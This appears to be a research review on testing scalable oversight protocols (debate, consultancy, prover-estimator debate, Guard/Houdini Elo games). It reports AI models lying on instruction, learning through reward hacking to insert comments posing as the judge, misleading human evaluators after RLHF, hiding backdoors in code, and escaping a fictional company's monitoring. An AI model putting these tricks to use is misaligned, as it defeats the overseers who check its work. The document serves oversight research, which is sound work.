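|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

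GPT-4o conceded almost regardless of who was right. Only Kimi was much more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. A dishonest agent that never conceded would probably win many of these exchanges.

Jiang and colleagues assume cooperative agents. They say that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model, but they did not test this. In their closest test, they told an agent to seek or resist agreement, which changed the result by at most one question out of 126. An easy next experiment would be to order one agent never to switch while the other stays honest.

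The paper also proves that disagreement resolution beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the agents' confidence is accurate enough. If $\beta$ is the larger of the two agents' mean squared errors in confidence, the chance that both end on the right answer is at least

$$1 - 8\beta$$

A debate judge who guesses at random is right 50% of the time, so the bound helps only if $\beta$ is below 0.0625. The experiments recorded confidence as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, so even an agent that is always right and always highly confident has an error of (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625. The proof may apply to agents with finer-grained confidence, but it gives no guarantee for the agents in this study as measured.

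### Who should choose the answer?

The most disputed setting is whether experimenters should assign answers to the agents. Julian Michael raised it in the same 2026 exchange with Elasky as the macro-F1 question. In Michael's view, a format whose critic may agree with the proposer is only a more elaborate way of grading answers. Michael granted that open consultancy is in some ways a more realistic baseline, but argued that scalable oversight research has to test the adversarial case. Michael did not say there that experimenters must assign the answers, but that preference is implicit in the design of Michael's 2023 study, which assigned them.

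Elasky accepted that the format is not adversarial. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* justifies the format on the grounds that a baseline consultant who must defend an answer it does not believe may argue badly, so a win over that consultant proves little. Elasky's team wants to train agents in both kinds of game. In the team's version, debaters gain or lose reward when they disagree, and both lose if they agree on a wrong answer.

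Kenton and colleagues say that open roles are closer to how a developer would use these protocols in training, and that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline. Yet their main results come from assigned roles. They suggest that a future version of open debate could let both debaters defend the same answer.

In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger argues for letting consultants choose which answer to defend. The argument requires only that agents be trained to be as convincing as possible, not that they be honest. Roger has accepted assigned consultancy for debugging an experiment, but thinks a study of how to use untrusted experts should compare debate with the best alternative that also resists scheming.

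Akbir Khan, who led one of the QuALITY debate studies, rejects Roger's claims that open consultancy resists scheming as well as assigned consultancy and is sometimes better than debate. The square-root example in the section on ASD is Khan's. Roger replied that debate will probably work better for very capable AIs, but that experiments are needed to show when and on which tasks its advantage begins to matter.

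Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to scoring either design by accuracy, because assigned consultancy is too easy to beat and open consultancy depends on how current models behave. In their test on GSM8K, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, and every time when they told it which answer was correct. ASD measures the reward for each choice, so researchers don't need to predict what the agent will choose.

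However, ASD still relies on forced lying, so it will be too high if models lie badly on request. Michael's and Elasky's concerns therefore apply to different runs, and a framework can require both assigned runs, to estimate how well lying would score, and open runs, to see how well the judge handles the mistakes agents actually make.

### An illustrative specification

The following comparison of debate and consultancy on programming problems is an illustration with example numbers. No study has proposed or run it.

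- Tasks: 700 problems with carefully checked tests, 100 of them for practice. Each has one program that passes and one plausible program that fails.
- Judges: three models of different strengths, with no further training. Protocols that train a judge have a separate ranking, in which the naive judge trains on the same problems.
- Prompts: the designers of each protocol may try five judge prompts on the practice problems, and must choose one before the test.
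- Budget: 24,000 tokens of agent output per run, including private reasoning and discarded drafts. The judge may read 2,000 of them and write up to 4,000 of its own. Designers choose the number of turns.
- Roles: three runs per problem, in which the agent defends the passing program, the failing program and a program it wrote itself. Nobody in the exchange learns the test results.
- Scores: the footnote's Brier version of ASD from the first two runs, and all four counts of right and wrong verdicts from the third, next to the naive judge's results. An unfinished run counts as a probability of 50%.

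With the same token budget as debate, consultancy's designers could use the tokens that debate gives its critic for more drafts or a second consultant, so debate could not win merely by using more tokens. If the per-problem difference in accuracy between the protocols has a standard deviation of 0.5, 600 problems give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5.7 percentage points.

The test needs 3,600 transcripts, or at most 86 million tokens of agent output. Jiang and colleagues paid between $0.90 and $15 per million output tokens for their agents. At those prices, the output would cost between about $80 and $1,300, with input and judging extra. All three judges can read the same transcripts unless a protocol lets the judge ask questions.

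If debate came out ahead on ASD but not in the runs where agents defended their own programs, a developer preparing for deceptive models would have good reason to use a critic, but a developer labelling the work of today's models would have little reason to.

The test could also include disagreement resolution. In the two assigned runs, the agent would be told to get its original program accepted, and its score would be based on that program even if it later switched. Refusing to concede would then be an obvious strategy, and the test would measure how often it worked.

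## Tests that train the agents or simulate the problem

In most tests so far, the dishonest agent is an ordinary model instructed to defend a false answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say their results hold only if current models can simulate honest and dishonest behaviour "reasonably well". They also warn that a protocol may do well only where there is an answer key. Several groups have tried to address one of these limits, either by training the agents or by building artificial problems of any size.

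### Instructed and learned deception

A model that is only instructed to lie will write the first lie it comes up with. Training favours whatever has persuaded the judge over thousands of tries, including tricks that no prompt asked for. If training raised the judge's belief in the false answer from 0.6 to 0.85 in the earlier consultancy example, and left the 0.8 for the true answer unchanged, ASD would fall from 0.29 to −0.06 and lying would score higher than honesty. Training should make honest arguments more persuasive too, so the change in ASD depends on which kind of argument improves more.

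*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that ordinary RLHF, with no instruction to deceive, made models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. Evaluators had 3 to 10 minutes per answer. After RLHF, their false-positive rate (how often they accepted wrong answers) rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and by 18.3% on programming problems.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, allows a closer comparison because it includes both kinds of deception. When the researchers told a model to give wrong answers to mathematics problems, it made unexplained leaps and sometimes gave itself away with lines such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". A model with normal instructions and no critic learned to insert comments that looked as if the judge had written them. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete.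 Training eliminated the instructed lying, and models told to give wrong answers reached about the same peak accuracy as models without that instruction.

Researchers have also looked for differences inside the models, using classifiers that detect lies from a model's internal activity. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), such detectors scored 0.90 to 1.00 at separating instructed lies from truthful answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored only 0.53 to 0.72 on lies the models told without instruction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found a smaller difference in one Llama model. A detector trained on instructed lies was 89% accurate on spontaneous ones, compared with 93% for a detector trained on spontaneous lies.

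These results make instructed lies a doubtful substitute for spontaneous ones, but they don't show that a debate judge would catch instructed lies more easily. The judge sees only the text, which can be similar for two lies that differ inside the model. A benchmark could instead use agents trained to deceive. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes 13 such models, each of which reasons privately about a hidden behaviour and denies it when asked. They would still be imperfect substitutes, because nobody trained them against the detectors they were used to test.

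Tests with answer keys may also be too easy to reveal the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can find the flaw. These tests use questions that somebody has already solved, so a good critic has a fair chance of finding the flaw in a wrong solution. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a program written as one giant function, which is probably full of bugs that even its author could not locate. In a comment under the post, Geoffrey Irving says that scalable oversight experiments have so far been too underpowered to detect this problem.

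### Training a model against flawed judges

The 2025 project *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* rewarded the agent for deception instead of instructing it to deceive. The task is a simplified version of the party game CodeNames, played on a board of six good words and four bad ones. The agent, Llama 2 7B, gives a clue. A fixed embedding model, which measures how similar words are in meaning, then guesses words in order of similarity to the clue and stops when it hits a bad one. The true score is the number of good words guessed before it stops.

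The judge is a short program that scores the clue by asking the embedding model which of two words is closer to it. Besides a flawless judge, the researchers wrote three kinds with known faults:

- The lazy judge ignores two of the six good words, so it underrates some clues.
- The negligent judge ignores two of the four bad words, so it overrates some clues.
- The biased judge halves the similarity of two bad words to the clue, which also makes it overrate some clues.

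In the basic protocol, the judge's score is the agent's reward. Under consultancy, the agent also lists the words its clue is meant for, and the judge only has to check whether the embedding model would guess all of them. The judge no longer needs to go through the good words, so laziness doesn't affect the score. In the critique protocol, a second model trains alongside the agent and names bad words that it claims the embedding model would guess before one of the listed words. The judge checks those objections, so negligence doesn't affect the score either. Neither protocol corrects the biased judge, because its comparisons are themselves wrong.

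During training, the agent can earn extra reward for fooling the judge, based on the gap between the flawed judge's score and the score a flawless judge would give. If the two scores agree, the reward doesn't change. Researchers can vary the size of this incentive to see how large it must be before the agent starts to exploit the judge.

The main measure compares the true score with the judge's score on 4,096 random games. A protocol fails if the agent is much worse than the judge believes. If both scores are low, the agent is bad at the game, but the supervisor knows it.

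This design lets the researchers predict which protocol should fix which fault, and they argue that any claim about real tasks needs a similar account of why the protocol works. However, the game leaves out an important danger, which is that a critique can be too persuasive. A commenter pointed out that this can't happen in the game because the strongest possible objection names the bad word closest to the clue, and that word determines the true score. The researchers replied that the biased judge covers this case, since it can misjudge how close a bad word is. But the biases they tested make bad words look less threatening, so they would not make a false objection more convincing.

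### Reinforcement learning in debate games

In the DeepMind study, a proposer solved competition-style mathematics problems and a critic argued that the solution was wrong. One model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and judged each exchange eight times. For example, if six of the eight votes went to the proposer, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The baseline was a proposer without a critic, with the same judge.

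Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the modest two-point gain, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

In early debate runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won almost every exchange. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors. By the end, the critic had learned to attack whether its prompt told it to be honest and confirm correct solutions or to attack every solution, because attacking was rewarded.

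The study also gives the best evidence so far that extra rounds can matter. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the proposer did better if it could rebut the critic. They didn't see this benefit in preliminary runs with the normal judge. The tests in earlier sections, which did not train the debaters, mostly found no gain from extra rounds.

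*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues that had a less encouraging result. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as proposer and critic on problems from MATH, a standard competition dataset, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Proposer accuracy rose over training and finished between the accuracy of a lone proposer and that of a model trained on the answer key. But in the four-turn version, the judge got much worse after about 50 steps and rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, sometimes after agreeing with it a turn earlier.

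This result would therefore count as a failure on a benchmark that scores the judge and as a success on one that scores the proposer. The proposer's accuracy matters if a developer will use its answers without further debate. If people will rely on the judge's verdicts, the same protocol has become dangerous. These plots came from a single random seed, but a run of 100 steps cost about $250, so repeating them would be affordable.

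### Selecting the best of many samples

Best-of-n selection imitates some of the effect of training without changing the model. The model writes several answers, and the experimenter keeps the one the judge rates highest. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, applied this to both sides of a debate in 2026. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the results.

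The researchers could then vary the pressure on each side by calculation alone. Rank the $N$ solutions from worst to best in the judge's eyes. If the proposer draws $n$ of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best, it ends up with the solution of rank $r$ with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being chosen when $n = 1$ and an 18% chance when $n = 10$. The same formula, with the ranking reversed, gives the probability that the critic chooses each of its critiques. A solution's value is its average score against critiques chosen this way, so a proposer under strong pressure picks solutions that still score well against strong critiques.

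The main experiments covered 28 questions from programming, formal proof and visual puzzles. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. On the first two tasks, debate also beat a proposer given more tokens to think with instead.

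Selecting the critic's best critiques made no measurable difference. This seems to conflict with the DeepMind study, in which a frozen critic did no better than no critic in preliminary runs. But Arcadia Alignment could not rule out small effects, because estimates get noisier as selection concentrates on a few samples. A frozen critic may also be good enough against a proposer that has had ten tries at a question, but fail against one that has trained on thousands of questions. A proposer can learn through training to pose as the judge, a trick that works on every problem, whereas selection on one question does not change how the model answers the next.

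The method takes about 52,500 calls to the debating model per question and costs around $500, twice the price of one of Wells's training runs. Its advantage is that it works with strong commercial models that outsiders can't retrain.

### A proof about debate, and an attempt to train it

Experiments like these cover only the problems and models that somebody has tried. Theorists instead try to prove that honesty is the best strategy for problems of any size. Prover-estimator debate is a protocol that Brown-Cohen and Irving designed to cope with obfuscated arguments. It works as follows:

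1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each of these is true.
3. The prover picks one and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or correct.
4. That smaller claim becomes the current claim, and the process repeats.

In each round the judge checks only whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with its earlier one. In the last round, where the claim should be simple, the judge decides directly whether it is true. The prover gains points if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses points if it was wrong. The estimator receives the opposite score.

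The proof shows that when the prover makes a long argument with a flaw it cannot locate, the estimator can give probabilities that the prover cannot tell from the truth. The prover then guesses the errors in those probabilities no better than chance, and its average reward is close to zero. An honest prover can guarantee itself some reward, so at equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy, the prover tells the truth. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) adds that the honest estimator needs only about as much computation as its dishonest opponent.

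The guarantee for honest provers requires stable arguments, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the main one. A proof with 100 steps, all of which must hold, is unstable. If the steps are independent and the estimator gives each a 99% chance, the whole proof has only a 37% chance, so the estimator can deny a true result while being off by one percentage point on each step. Beth Barnes, who first described obfuscated arguments, commented under the post that this requirement excludes any argument in which errors can add up, and that the result should not much change anyone's view of the problem.

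Stability also affects the scoring. Points grow by a factor of $r$ each round, and $r$ must be at least $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of error that the argument can tolerate. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the fifth round is worth at least 100 million times as much as the first. A model seems unlikely to learn much from the early rounds, and Brown-Cohen and Irving say that the protocol as written may be too restrictive for a working training algorithm. They say the biggest empirical question is finding a training set-up that supports the theory.

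In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made a first attempt at training a prover and an estimator. They used Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and questions from QuALITY. A stronger model labelled the smaller claims as true or false. The estimator trained on those labels after every batch of debates, and the prover trained on its rewards after every fifth batch.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. With the 1-billion-parameter model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's smaller claims often had little relevance to the claim they were supposed to support. The larger models did no better, although the 8-billion-parameter version took four days to train.

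Guan and Hou argue that this is a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can learn, not just a matter of scale. Their data support a weaker conclusion. The prover was updated once every five batches, so a run of 100 batches gave it only 20 updates, and its behaviour hardly changed during training. It barely learned, so it did not reach a bad equilibrium through learning. Guan and Hou also list small models and shallow debates among their limitations, and accept that the result does not refute the theory.

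Even successful training would not test two of the proof's assumptions. Irving says that the two sides must know roughly the same things, which is reasonable for two copies of one model but not for a model facing a much stronger one. The proof also assumes that the judge makes no systematic mistakes. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Voudouris and others that such mistakes could let dishonest debaters win.

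### Elo ratings for both sides

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, proposed a yardstick for a different question: how oversight holds up as the gap between supervisor and supervised grows. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which supervises, and a Houdini, which tries to escape supervision. Many models play each role against one another, and each gets a separate Elo rating for each role. A Guard with rating $E_G$ beats a Houdini with rating $E_H$ with probability

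$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a 400-point deficit gives it 9%.

They then relate each rating to the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. They expect skill at a game to stay flat until a model is able enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off when further ability no longer helps. Where a game shows no sign of levelling off, they use only a straight line.

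The final step is to chain games together. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises one stronger still. Every link must hold, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step:

$$p_{\text{win}}(n) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p(G_j, H_j)$$

Here $G_j$ and $H_j$ are the game ratings of the Guard and Houdini at step $j$. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point to both ratings, and that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. If the final Houdini is 400 points stronger in general ability, oversight succeeds 50% of the time with one step and 58% with two. Without the Guard's advantage, the success rate falls from 9% with one step to 6% with two.

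The table shows the predicted success in each of the four games with a 400-point gap in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the Houdini does | What the Guard does | Who gains more from general ability | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides its identity from five villagers | Votes out the hidden player | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argues for an assigned answer | Judges the debate | Guard | 51.7% |
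| Backdoor Code | Hides a harmful change in a program | Audits the program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | Monitors it | Guard | 9.4% |

The percentages can't rank the games as methods of oversight. Debate's score is far higher than the others, but a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time, while random players almost never win the other games. The slopes are more useful, though debate's also needs caution because both debaters count as Houdinis. A stronger model argues more skilfully for the truth as well as against it, so debate's flat rating does not mean that stronger models are no better at deceiving.

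In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their programs worked, not because their backdoors were harder to spot. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they produced all of this behaviour by prompting, since many of the models could not be fine-tuned. Like the expected agent score, their method extrapolates from simulated dishonesty, but it has the advantage of also measuring how the supervisor improves.

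### Synthetic scalable oversight

Synthetic scalable oversight replaces language with an artificial world where researchers can make problems as large as they like and still know every answer. Its developers have so far built a version in which agents work together to prove theorems.

The world is a random graph. Each theorem has two nodes, one for the statement and one for its negation, and the links between nodes represent how much a proof of one would help to prove another. The program draws the links from a model that produces a few central theorems and many peripheral ones. It then assigns mutually consistent truth values and link strengths, hides both from the agents, and marks some theorems as targets.

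The agents are neural networks with fewer than 10,000 parameters in total, and they see only part of the graph. At each step, an agent can try to prove a statement from ones it has already proved, propose a new statement, or estimate whether a statement is true and what might help to prove it. It can also publish results and send signals to the others. None of this requires language, because the program uses the graph to check whether each attempt succeeds.

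A mechanism then determines the agents' rewards. It might reward every agent when a target is proved, or let agents offer bounties for useful steps. The developers represent a mechanism as another small network, with under 500 parameters, that turns the agents' signals and results into rewards. To test one, they train new agents under it and measure how quickly those agents prove the targets. Dozens of these training runs take minutes on eight GPUs, so a search program can test mechanisms automatically. After trying about 4,000, the program had found one that beat team rewards, a prediction market and a reward for every proof. The developers don't yet know how to interpret it.

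The debate versions exist only as proposals. In the simplest, each node is a claim, and the links describe how the judge thinks the claims bear on one another. Two debaters take turns revealing nodes, and the judge calculates the probability of the main claim from those nodes. The correct answer is whatever the judge would believe after seeing the whole graph. This definition lets researchers test whether debaters can mislead a judge by choosing what to show, but not whether the judge's beliefs are wrong to begin with. Like the CodeNames protocols, it offers no protection against bias.

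The hardest part is making the graph realistic. Libraries of formal mathematics leave out useless theorems, and without those theorems in the graph, rewarding agents for proving anything at all would look like a good policy. The developers have not yet run their own test, which is to check whether a synthetic debate ranks protocols in the same order as experiments with language models do.

### What each kind of test can establish

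| Approach | Where dishonest behaviour comes from | Problems covered | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted tests | Instructions | Those with an answer key | Trained agents may lie differently |
| Best-of-n selection | The judge's favourites among a model's normal outputs | Those with an answer key | Selection can't teach tricks that work across problems |
| Training | The judge's rewards | Those with an answer key | Results depend on details such as word limits |
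| Synthetic worlds | The judge's rewards | Any size | The graph may not resemble real arguments |
| Proofs | Any strategy within stated limits | Any size | The assumptions may fail, or training may not reach equilibrium |

Prompted tests are better at ruling protocols out than at approving them. If an agent instructed to lie scores higher than an honest one, there is little reason to expect training to fix the problem. If the honest agent scores higher, an agent could still learn to lie more successfully through training. Because prompted tests don't require training, it would be sensible to run them first, discard the protocols that fail, and train agents only under the rest.

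Tests that train the agents come closest to what developers would do, but so far they have used models as judges and have mostly covered mathematics. Running the same models with and without a word limit on the critic would show how much of the disagreement between the DeepMind study and Wells's comes from that limit.

Proofs and synthetic worlds are the only methods available for problems too large to have an answer key, and both need evidence from smaller experiments to be believable. Researchers can use a proof to identify which conditions to check, such as whether honest arguments on real questions are usually stable. They can also test whether a synthetic debate reproduces known results. The DeepMind finding on rebuttals would be a good first target because it gives a specific prediction that an extra round should help a weak judge and make little difference to a stronger one.
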